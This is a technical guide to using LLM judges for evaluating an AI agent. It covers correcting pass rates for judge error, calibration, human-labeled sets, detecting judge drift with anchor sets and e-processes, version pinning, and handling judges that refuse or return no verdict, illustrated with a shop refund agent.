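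Moderate agreement with people is also weak evidence that a judge's scores are valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scoring methods that took no account of the quality being judged could still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### Correcting a pass rate

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true pass rate. For the shop, the label is "good", so sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The replies that pass are a mixture of good ones and bad ones:

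observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers have long used it for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

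Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 86% of replies. The corrected rate is (0.86 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.66 / 0.75, which is 88%. Now suppose the judge becomes more lenient and its specificity falls to 0.60, while the agent stays the same. Out of 1,000 replies:

| Specificity | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Observed pass rate |
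|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 836 of 880 | 24 of 120 | 86.0% |
| 0.60 | 836 of 880 | 48 of 120 | 88.4% |

The agent appears to have improved by 2.4 points. If the team applied the correction with the old specificity, it would get 91.2% and see an even larger improvement.

A judge's errors also make real changes look smaller. The observed change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a quantity called Youden's J. The shop's original judge has a J of 0.75, so a true fall from 90% to 80% shows up as a fall from 87.5% to 80%. Detecting it with the same false-alarm and miss rates as before takes about 410 trials per version instead of 214.

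The correction divides by J, so it fails when J is zero. This is the case for PowerBench's harm check, where J is 0 + 1 − 1. The judge reports no harm whatever the true rate is, so no formula can recover that rate from its verdicts.

### The uncertainty in a corrected rate

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and these estimates add uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a standard error that includes it. Before small-sample adjustments, it is

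√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the observed pass rate over n replies, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good replies, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones.

Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad replies, and the judge scores another 1,000. The corrected rate is 88%, with a 95% interval from about 82% to 94%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 84% to 88%. In a simulation of a weaker judge with the same numbers of labels and replies, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

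Having the judge score more replies hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Even with an unlimited number of scored replies, the shop's margin of error would shrink only from 5.9 points to 5.2. Following a rule in the same paper, the shop would label about 150 good and 50 bad replies, which would cut the margin to 5.3 points. But with only 50 bad replies, the true specificity could be anywhere from 67% to 89% when the measured value is 80%. The shop also wants to know how many bad replies get past the judge, so an even split of good and bad replies suits it better.

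A team can also find the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from peer reviews made similar points. The judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew a random sample of papers and plausible error rates for the judge, calculated the corrected rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing whole papers accounts for the resemblance between comments on the same paper. The shop should draw whole scenarios for the same reason.

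If the shop needs only one estimate, people may do better without the judge:

| Use of 200 human labels | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's errors on 100 good and 100 bad replies, then correct its pass rate | 5.9 |
| Label 200 random replies and ignore the judge | 4.5 |
| Label 200 random replies and add the average difference between people and judge to the judge's pass rate | 4.2 |

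On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues also found that using the labels only for human evaluation would have given a more precise estimate than the correction for all seven judges they tested. The correction becomes worthwhile when a team can reuse the same error rates for the next 20 versions of its agent, which the other two methods don't allow.

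### When error rates don't carry over

Reusing error rates assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every version's replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on two small models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. A biology comparison that applied the same error rates to both models confidently favored the wrong one.

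The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent's replies warmer, and the judge is more lenient toward warm replies, so its specificity on them is 0.60. The true pass rate falls from 88% to 86%, but the judge passes 87.3%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 89.7%, so the 2-point drop appears as a 1.7-point gain.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each version and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. This requires new labels for every version, so it gives up some of the savings from reuse. If J is low for either version, the team needs a better judge or more human labels, because a different formula won't help much.

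### Declining to report a score

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a routine procedure for this check. The method calibrates a cheap judge's scores against a small set of trusted labels, then tests whether the calibration still holds for each new version.

Suppose the shop's judge scores replies from 1 to 5. People label a sample from the old version, and the team calculates how often they approve replies with each score. It then applies those rates to 1,000 replies from the new version:

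| Judge's score | Approved by people in the old sample | Replies from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 600 |
| 4 | 85% | 300 |
| 3 | 50% | 100 |

The estimated pass rate is 0.6 × 96% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 88%. The full method fits a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises, and can adjust for features such as reply length.

Next, people label a small sample of the new version's replies. For each reply, the team subtracts the predicted approval from the actual approval, then averages the differences. If the average clearly differs from zero, the team either recalibrates with labels from the new version or doesn't report a pass rate for it.

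Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The calibration overestimated the unhelpful version's quality by 0.31, but the check detected the error, so the method did not report a quality level for that version. With trusted labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly at one fourteenth of the cost. Across all settings, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly. In 50 repetitions, 95% intervals based on the raw scores never contained the true value, while those from the calibrated method contained it about 95% of the time.

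The trusted labels came from GPT-5, however, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge's scores can predict an expensive judge's, but not that either set of scores matches human ratings. A deliberately unhelpful chatbot is also easy to detect. If the shop checked only 50 replies, it would usually miss an overestimate of 6 points.

A judge that scores too high or too low can still rank versions correctly if it is equally wrong about all of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that its judge scored answers about half a point lower than people did on a five-point scale, but ranked the models in much the same way. In PowerBench, one judge found refusals in 16% of responses and a second found them in 12%, but they agreed on which condition had more refusals in 71 of 75 comparisons. This kind of bias has little effect on a gate that compares two versions, but it can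 make a gate with a fixed minimum, such as 85%, pass or fail the wrong versions.

### Building the human-labeled set

The people who label replies need to know the subject. For the Colombian law benchmark, a legal expert scored 323 answers, and two students checked every law the answers cited. The shop should use experienced refund staff and hide the agent's version and the judge's verdict from them. In PowerBench, the annotators were given exactly the same information as the judge, which tests the judge's reasoning fairly. But the shop's staff should also be able to look up the order, even if the judge can't, because a reply that promises the wrong amount is bad whether or not the judge could have detected the error.

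If 12% of replies are bad, a random sample of 200 contains only about 24 bad ones. The team can add more from past complaints and older versions of the agent. The number of bad replies needed depends on how precisely the team wants to measure the judge's specificity. With a measured specificity of 80%, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 87% with 100 bad replies, and from 76% to 84% with 400.

Labeling 100 replies that the judge passed and 100 that it failed helps find bad replies but distorts the judge's error rates. The shop's judge has a true sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 80%, but in this sample they would appear to be 76% and 96%. To correct this, the team has to weight each group by its share of all replies, here 86% for passed and 14% for failed. PowerBench also chose half of its 60 items from responses that a judge had called refusals, so its sensitivity of 93% and specificity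 of 84% are unsuitable for correcting refusal rates without similar weights.

At least two people should label each reply independently, with a third to settle disagreements. In PowerBench, three of the five annotators labeled each item, and the majority decided. The team should keep the individual labels, because the agreement between people indicates how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.77 on one question, while the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The judge therefore agreed with the consensus about as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

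The standard is too easy to meet when people disagree a lot. If two members of the shop's staff often differ on whether a reply is clear, the team should rewrite the rubric and label the replies again before it attributes disagreements to the judge. It shouldn't discard the disputed replies, because the remaining ones would be easier and the judge would look more accurate than it is. The team should also count replies on which the judge returns no verdict, as a separate group.

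The team should use one part of the set to improve the judge's prompt and another to measure the judge's error rates, for the same reason that it hides some scenarios from developers. It can also keep some items unchanged as an anchor set for checking the judge over time.

### Error rates for each kind of mistake

Suppose the labeled set contains 100 bad replies, and the judge catches 80:

| Fault in the reply | Replies | Caught by the judge |
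|---|---|---|
| Unclear explanation | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Promise of money the shop doesn't owe | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All bad replies | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The overall figure hides how poorly the judge catches the more expensive mistake. It also depends on how often the agent makes each kind of mistake. If a prompt edit made half of the bad replies contain false promises, the judge's specificity would fall from 80% to 57.5%, even though the judge hadn't changed.

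Published checks show that a judge can agree well with people on one question or set of cases and poorly on another. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), two reviewers checked one judge on 200 responses. The judge's kappas with the reviewers were 0.89 and 0.93 on whether a model helped, deflected or refused. They were only 0.56 and 0.50 on whether the model had cited a separate risk of harm, because the judge reported such risks too often. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with people was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones, a drop that a labeled set of only ordinary cases would have missed.

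A judge can also detect a mistake that none of its scoring categories covers. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and 113 of those conversations lost marks for tone of voice. None of the notes affected the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects.

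The shop's rubric should therefore have a separate question for each kind of mistake that matters, and the gate should use the answers. The team should also measure how often the gate stops bad replies, since an accurate judge doesn't help if the gate doesn't act on its verdicts. A judge that catches only one in five false promises of money shouldn't be used to check for them. Code can instead compare any amount in the reply with the refund table.

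## Telling a changed judge from a worse agent

Last week the shop's judge passed 86% of the refund agent's replies, and this week it passed 78%. The agent may have got worse, or the judge may have changed because the provider updated its model or a colleague edited its prompt. It's also possible that neither the agent nor the judge has changed, but customers have started asking about things the judge handles badly.

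The score can't show which of these happened. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call one part of the problem the evaluator-replacement ambiguity. When a score moves after a team replaces its judge, the new judge may be more accurate, biased in a different way, or weak on different items. To find the cause, the team needs other evidence:

| What changed | Judge's scores on old, stored replies | People's verdicts on new replies | Agreement between judge and people on new replies |
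|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Same | Worse | Usually the same |
| The judge | Different | Same | Usually different |
| The cases | Same | Could go either way | Worse |

Re-scoring old replies takes only a few calls to the judge. The other two checks need people to label new replies, so teams are more likely to skip them.

### When the cases change and the judge doesn't

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, produced this kind of drift on purpose. They used online-shopping conversations in German and English that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. In each run, a judge scored 500 turns in sequence. The judge's model stayed the same, but at set points a program rewrote its prompt to match the human ratings so far. After turn 214, the researchers switched abruptly to turns with a different distribution of human ratings.

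The table covers one version, in which the program rewrote only the scoring rubric. The error is the average distance from the human rating, in points.

| Turns | Judge's error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the switch | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| 215–265, just after the switch | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| 266–417, after the next rewrite | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500, after the last rewrite | 0.52 | 25% lower |

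By these figures, the original prompt's error fell from about 0.88 to 0.59 at the switch, so the new turns weren't harder in themselves. The rewritten rubric had probably become too specialized to the earlier turns, although Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiment doesn't prove this. With a different method, which revised the instructions and then added worked examples, the error rose only from 0.41 to 0.49.

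Correcting the rubric quickly also helped. When the program rewrote it as soon as the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4, the error for the whole run was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But the program had an immediate human rating for every turn, which a real team wouldn't have.

The shop could run into the same problem in January. Suppose it tuned the judge's prompt on October's replies, in which a good reply nearly always asked for the order number. Customers returning gifts don't have one, so the agent correctly asks for a gift receipt, and the judge fails the reply. The team wouldn't discover the judge's error by re-scoring October's replies.

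### What pinning the judge prevents

The simplest protection against a changed judge is to pin it by requesting an exact version instead of the latest one. Snowflake's *Version targeting for Cortex Agent and Cortex Analyst evaluations* (2026) describes a pin that covers the judge's model, prompt, rubric and thresholds. All four matter, because an edited rubric can change scores as much as a new model can.

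A test can pin its judge's version loosely or exactly. Reini, Botwick and Orimoloye explain in *Best Practices for Evaluating Cortex Agents* that "v3" still picks up Snowflake's refinements to prompts and thresholds, while "v3_0" freezes everything. When Snowflake retires a judge, unpinned tests move to a newer one and their scores may shift. Pinned tests stop with an error, which is better because nobody will mistake it for a worse agent.

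Pinning leaves several gaps:

- **Some names aren't versions.** *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that one kind of Gemini name always leads to the latest stable model, and that "deepseek-chat" has stood for a series of models.
- **A provider can change what runs behind a fixed version.** According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may change their software or hardware, or modify the model to block new jailbreaks. The paper detects such changes from the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, but only 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter return them.
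- **Versions disappear.** Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to one of 12 judges partway through the study, when the provider classed the model as outdated.
- **The cases can still change**, as they did in PromptOps.

An unnoticed update can do a lot of damage. Sunkavalli had the 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five pairs of judges were older and newer models from the same company:

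| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see a large drop in writing scores even if the students wrote equally well. The direction of the change is also hard to predict, since one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it harsher.

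### Re-scoring replies that never change

A reply that the agent wrote in March can't get worse by June. If the judge scores it differently in June, either the judge has changed or its verdict varies by chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, builds a monitor on this idea:

1. **Freeze an anchor set.** People label a set of replies, and the team puts them aside before monitoring starts.
2. **Measure the baseline.** The judge scores every anchor, and the team records how far its scores are from the human labels on average.
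3. **Keep re-scoring.** After every fifth live reply, for example, a program picks one anchor at random and sends it to the current judge.
4. **Calculate the gap.** If y is the judge's score and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the gap is g = (y − h + 1)/2. It is 0.5 when they agree and lower when the judge is harsher than people.
5. **Add up the evidence.** Each gap raises or lowers a running total, and the program raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed level.

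Suppose the shop's anchors are 100 good replies and 100 bad ones. At the start, the judge fails 5 of the good replies and passes 20 of the bad ones. The gap is 0 for those 5, 1 for those 20 and 0.5 for the other 175, so the baseline q₀ is 0.5375.

The running total works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each new gap multiplies the money by

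e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. The program must choose λ before it sees the next score. Li sets it from the earlier gaps, but a constant λ of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Judge's verdict on the anchor | Gap | Money multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a good reply | 0 | 1.5375 |
| Agrees with people | 0.5 | 1.0375 |
| Passes a bad reply | 1 | 0.5375 |

Now suppose an update makes the judge fail many replies that contain no apology. The first five anchors might go like this:

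| Anchor | Verdict | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees | $1.04 |
| 2 | Fails a good reply | $1.60 |
| 3 | Fails a good reply | $2.45 |
| 4 | Passes a bad reply | $1.32 |
| 5 | Fails a good reply | $2.03 |

If the updated judge fails 40 of the 100 good anchors and passes 10 of the bad ones, the money grows by about 9% per anchor. It reaches $20, the shop's alarm level, after roughly 36 anchors, or 180 live replies.

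### Why the team can check after every score

If the judge hasn't changed, the multipliers average exactly 1 over the 200 anchors, so the gambler expects neither to gain nor to lose.

In a fair game without debt, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, a gambler could stop at $20 and make a profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. Jean Ville proved this in 1939. Because the limit covers the whole game, the team can check the total after every score without raising the risk of a false alarm.

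Statisticians call a running total of this kind an e-process. The shop needs two, one to detect a harsher judge and one to detect a more lenient one. Each has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the overall risk is at most 10%. For a judge that rates R qualities, the alarm level is 2R/α, where α is the acceptable risk. Li's first experiment has five qualities and an α of 10%, which gives a level of 100.

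The sequential test for comparing agent versions also lets the team check results constantly, but the team has to specify two success rates in advance. An e-process estimates the size of the change as results come in and can run for as long as the agent is in use.

The bet is fair only if the baseline is exact. It is exact in Li's experiments, because re-scoring an anchor with an unchanged judge returns the stored score. A live judge may give different verdicts on the same reply, so a baseline from a single pass will be slightly off. Over months, even a small error could build up into a false alarm. The shop should score every anchor several times at the start and use the average.

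### The guard window

A second e-process monitors live replies for a drop in quality. In Li's design, a cheap judge scores every reply, and the main judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. The live alarm sounds when there is enough evidence that the average score for any one quality on any one topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level.

A harsher judge can trigger both alarms, because it gives lower scores to new replies and anchors alike. A worse agent affects only the live replies. When the live alarm sounds first, the team therefore has to wait to see whether the anchor alarm follows. The guard window, W, is the number of live replies it waits. The monitor gives one of three verdicts:

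- **None:** neither alarm has sounded.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm sounds first, or within W replies of the live alarm.
- **System**, which for the shop means the agent: the live alarm sounds, and no anchor alarm follows within W replies.

For example, if W is 300 and the live alarm sounds at reply 900, the shop waits until reply 1,200 before blaming the agent.

### Li's experiments

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets with human ratings, one of answers from AI assistants and one of summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and Li repeated each test with 60 random seeds. The main setup used 200 anchors, with one re-scored after every five items, and a main judge that scored 30% of live items.

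In the first test, Li replaced the main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient and raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. It detected no change in the other 10. Detection typically took about 500 items, or 100 anchors.

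The monitor never attributed a score change to the system in this test, but that isn't strong evidence that it can tell a changed judge from a worse agent. As Li acknowledges, the live alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off.

A second test was harder. Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On the assistant answers, this lowered scores for four of the five qualities by 0.04 to 0.15. Li ran 60 simulations in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the system got worse too. The table shows how many of the 120 runs the monitor wrongly blamed on the system alone:

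| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

With the longest window, the monitor gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. The summaries were easier because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more, which triggered the anchor alarm sooner.

The 60 seeds reshuffle the same stored scores, so they show how reliably the monitor catches these two changes, not how it would handle others. The monitor was also less reliable at its original job of detecting a worse system. When only the system got worse, it attributed the change to the system in 41 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

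Li also compared the anchor e-process with two older methods, using the same anchor scores from the first dataset:

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the lenient judge | Detected the strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test, which Li describes as standard practice, compares the average gap over a recent window with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Repeating any significance test without a correction produces too many false alarms, and 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the judge had changed. The Page–Hinkley test avoids most false alarms, but only after the team tunes it on separate data in which nothing changed. It also missed most cases of the lenient judge.

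The 97% for the lenient judge is lower than the 60 out of 60 in the main experiment. The comparison seems to leave out alarms that came before the change, so two of the 60 were probably false alarms that happened to give the right answer.

### Why too few anchors put the blame on the agent

When the judge becomes harsher, it can trigger both the live alarm and the anchor alarm. If the anchor alarm comes too late, the monitor reports the judge's change as a decline in the agent.

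Li showed this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25, with a guard window of 50. With 200 anchors and a check after every five items, the anchor alarm took about 120 items to fire, and the monitor attributed the drop to the system in none of the 60 runs on the assistant answers. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20 items, the alarm took about 420 items, and the monitor attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs. The monitor still detected a change, but a team that acted on that attribution would have rolled back a healthy system.

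Li changed the number of anchors and the frequency of checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Frequency probably matters more for speed, because each check adds one piece of evidence however large the anchor set is. A larger set is still useful because it covers more kinds of reply.

Improving the live monitor can increase the share of runs wrongly blamed on the system. With the stricter prompt and a guard window of 50, that share rose from 3% with the most economical live monitor to 33% when the main judge scored 30% of items. The more sensitive monitor reacts sooner to the judge's lower scores. A team that upgrades the monitor should also check anchors more often or wait longer.

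Li's main settings cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item, or around 70% with the longest guard window. At Li's price of $0.00156 per call, scoring all of the shop's 40,000 monthly messages would cost $62, so the monitor would cost about $40 to $44. The anchor checks account for about $12 of that. A version at 21% of the full cost missed most system regressions. These figures exclude the time people spend labeling anchors.

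### A fresh human sample every week

An anchor set can't reveal that customers have begun to ask different questions. For that, people have to label new replies.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this. Its judge checks short texts that explain why the service recommends a film or series. Each week during an online test, people rated about 300 of these explanations. At least three people rated each one, and the majority decided the correct label. The sample included explanations that the judge had passed on the first attempt, passed after a revision or rejected. Netflix sampled newer titles more heavily because it expected the judge to fail on those first.

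Netflix compares the judge with the raters instead of a fixed target. On each measure, such as the share of bad explanations caught, the judge must score at least the raters' average minus two standard deviations. Suppose three raters match the majority on 92%, 94% and 96% of items. The average is 94% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the judge needs 90%. If the raters score 84%, 91% and 98% on a harder sample, the judge needs only 77%.

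This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but three raters give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. One careless rater could lower the threshold enough to hide a real decline. In the five-week test the judge never fell below the threshold, so the automatic re-tuning that an alert should trigger has never run on the live service.

The weekly review also found problems that the agreement measures missed. Some explanations compared stand-up comedy specials that had the same labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix revises its rater guidelines and then re-tunes the judge to match.

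A lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass can be caused by either a worse generator or a stricter judge. Kong and colleagues suggest that it points to a worse generator and not to judge drift, but the fall alone can't show this. The weekly human labels make it possible to tell the two apart.

Rating 300 items a week with three raters per item means 900 ratings, or 15 hours of work at a minute each, which is probably too much for the shop. It could instead use anchors to watch for changes in the judge and have two people label 50 new replies a week, mostly about new products or policies. After a month, it would have 200 labeled replies to compare with the judge's verdicts.

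### What an anchor set can miss

**Anchor labels can become outdated.** If the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, an anchor that approves a refund after 29 days is now wrong but still has the label "good". Once the team updates the judge's rubric, the judge will correctly fail the reply, and the anchor alarm may sound. If the team doesn't update the rubric, the outdated judge will still agree with the outdated label, and the alarm won't sound. Li recommends relabeling the anchors periodically. The shop should also relabel them after every policy change, then measure a new baseline.

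**The anchors may not resemble live replies.** In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored research proposals with old and new judges and compared the shift in scores on 48 anchors with the shift on a larger pool. A new version of Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors instead underestimated the shift, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Anchors can therefore show that a judge has changed but still give a poor estimate of how much its live scores will move.

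Li's anchor monitor also combines all topics, so it might miss a judge that changed only on gift-card replies. The shop could run a separate e-process for its most expensive topic, but each additional e-process raises the alarm threshold and slows detection.

**Errors can cancel out.** Li's e-process tests only the average gap. If an update makes the shop's judge fail 10 more good anchors and pass 10 more bad ones, the judge is worse, but the average gap is still 0.5375. The bet therefore stays fair, and the monitor can't detect the change. Separate bets on the good and bad anchors would fix this, but the shop would then have four bets instead of two, and the alarm level would rise from $20 to $40.

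**The agent and the judge can change together.** In Li's 60 runs on assistant answers where both got worse, the monitor with the longest guard window gave the verdict "judge" in 53. Li counts this as correct, because a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable. But that verdict doesn't rule out a worse agent, so the shop should re-score its recent replies with the old judge or, if that is no longer available, have people label a sample. It can avoid causing the problem by never editing the agent's and the judge's prompts in the same week.

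### Replacing a judge and re-scoring old runs

A newer judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues made nine comparisons between successive releases of the MiniMax model and found no significant gain in accuracy. A team whose judge works can therefore keep it until the provider announces its retirement, then replace it while both versions are still available.

The first step is to have the old and new judges score the same anchors. Because the comparison is paired, a small set can be enough. In Sunkavalli's study, re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. This check needs no human labels, but without them the team can't tell whether the new judge is closer to people's verdicts.

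Zhang and Yang propose three checks, which take about 200 calls to the judge:

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell good work from bad? | More than half of its scores are identical, or good and bad anchors get almost the same scores | Don't use it |
| Does it rank items in the same order? | The two judges' rankings differ more than repeated rankings by either judge | Re-score old work, or keep the old judge |
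| Has the whole scale moved? | More than 10% of items land on the other side of the cut-off | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

They set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so other teams should treat them as a starting point. But the checks catch failures that an average would hide. After an update, one Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have missed the problem.

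Adjusting the scale also has limits. After the change to GPT-5.5, the two judges put 33% of the proposals on different sides of the cut-off, and an adjustment based on the anchors reduced this to 19%. No such adjustment can correct the ranking, because it gives the same new score to any two items that had the same old score.

The shop's judge only passes or fails replies, so it has no scale to adjust, and most of its verdicts will normally be the same. The shop should compare how many good and bad anchors each judge gets right, then re-score its old runs.

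Suppose the old judge passed 172 of the current agent's 200 stored replies, or 86%, and the new judge passes 156 of the same replies, or 78%. The new judge then passes 157 of 200 replies from a new version of the agent, or 78.5%. The two versions are almost equal under the same judge, but comparing the new version's 78.5% with the old 86% would suggest a serious regression. At Li's prices, re-scoring 200 replies costs about 31 cents. Running the agent again would cost $10 at 5 cents a trial, and the replies would be different.

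The team can re-score only if it has kept everything the judge needs, such as the customer's message, the order details and the reply. A saved pass rate isn't enough. The team should also keep the old judge's verdict on every anchor, because once that judge is gone, those verdicts are the only direct link between the two sets of scores.

To track long-term trends, the team can re-score a random sample from each past month. If it has only the old averages, it can estimate the difference between the judges from items that people have scored. With 100 human-scored essays, Sunkavalli removed the false 133-point decline almost entirely on average, although a single estimate could still be off by about 13 points. The typical error in individual scores, averaged over the 12 judges, fell only from 191 points to 160.

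The new judge also needs its own error rates, baseline and e-process, and a separate line in any chart of scores. Snowflake's software already charts each version separately because, as Reini and colleagues warn, scores from different versions aren't comparable.

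## Judges that refuse or return no verdict

The methods for measuring a judge's accuracy and detecting its drift assume the judge always answers. Suppose a customer writes that the cracked kettle scalded her hand and that she will burn down the warehouse unless she gets her money back. The refund agent handles this well, but when the shop sends the conversation to the judge, the provider's safety filter blocks the request. The shop gets no verdict on the agent's reply, and its software needs a rule for such cases.

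### How refusals can raise a pass rate

Suppose the shop has 100 stored replies, of which 85 should pass, and the judge is right whenever it gives a verdict. At first it refuses to judge 10 replies and passes 81 of the other 90. After the judge is updated, it refuses 25 and passes 72 of the other 75. If the software leaves refusals out of the pass rate, the reported rate rises from 90% to 96%, although the replies are the same.

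| | Good replies: passed | Good replies: no verdict | Bad replies: failed | Bad replies: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 81 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| After the update | 72 | 13 | 3 | 12 |

The rate rises because the judge now refuses to grade 12 of the 15 bad replies but only 13 of the 85 good ones. This could easily happen in practice, because conversations about threats, injuries and fraud are the most likely to trigger a refusal and are also hard for the agent to handle well.

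Other simple rules also give the wrong answer:

| Rule for refusals | Before | After | Apparent change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 96% | +6 |
| Count them as fails | 81% | 72% | −9 |
| Count them as passes | 91% | 97% | +6 |
| True pass rate | 85% | 85% | 0 |

Counting refusals as fails gives the worst case, and counting them as passes gives the best case. If the judge passes P of n items and gives no verdict on M, the true pass rate lies between

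P/n and (P + M)/n

For the shop, that is 81% to 91% before the update and 72% to 97% after it. The width of the range always equals the no-verdict rate, here 10% before the update and 25% after. The change between the two months could be from a fall of 19 points (91% to 72%) to a rise of 16 (81% to 97%). These bounds allow only for missing verdicts, and a real judge's mistakes and sampling error add more uncertainty.

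The team can narrow the range by comparing only the replies that received a verdict both times. If the 75 replies judged after the update were all among the original 90, the judge passed 72 of them in both months, so the apparent rise disappears. But this comparison leaves out the replies the judge refuses, so it would miss a change in how the agent handles threats.

Human labels solve that problem. If people label the 25 refused replies, they will find 13 good ones, and 72 + 13 gives the correct total of 85.

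### Five outcomes to record separately

| Outcome | Example | How the shop should count it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's block | A safety filter stops the judge, and the answer is empty | No verdict |
| Written refusal | "I can't assess this conversation" | No verdict |
| Unreadable answer | "Mostly fine", or an answer cut off before the verdict | No verdict |
| Error | The provider's server doesn't respond | No verdict, unless a retry succeeds |
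| Verdict that the agent refused | "Fail: the agent refused a valid claim" | A fail |

The last outcome belongs in the pass rate because the judge has returned a verdict. Software that searches the judge's answer for phrases like "can't help" can mistake this outcome for a written refusal by the judge, since the judge may be quoting the agent. If a filter blocks the agent rather than the judge, the customer gets no help, so the trial should fail unless the scenario calls for a refusal.

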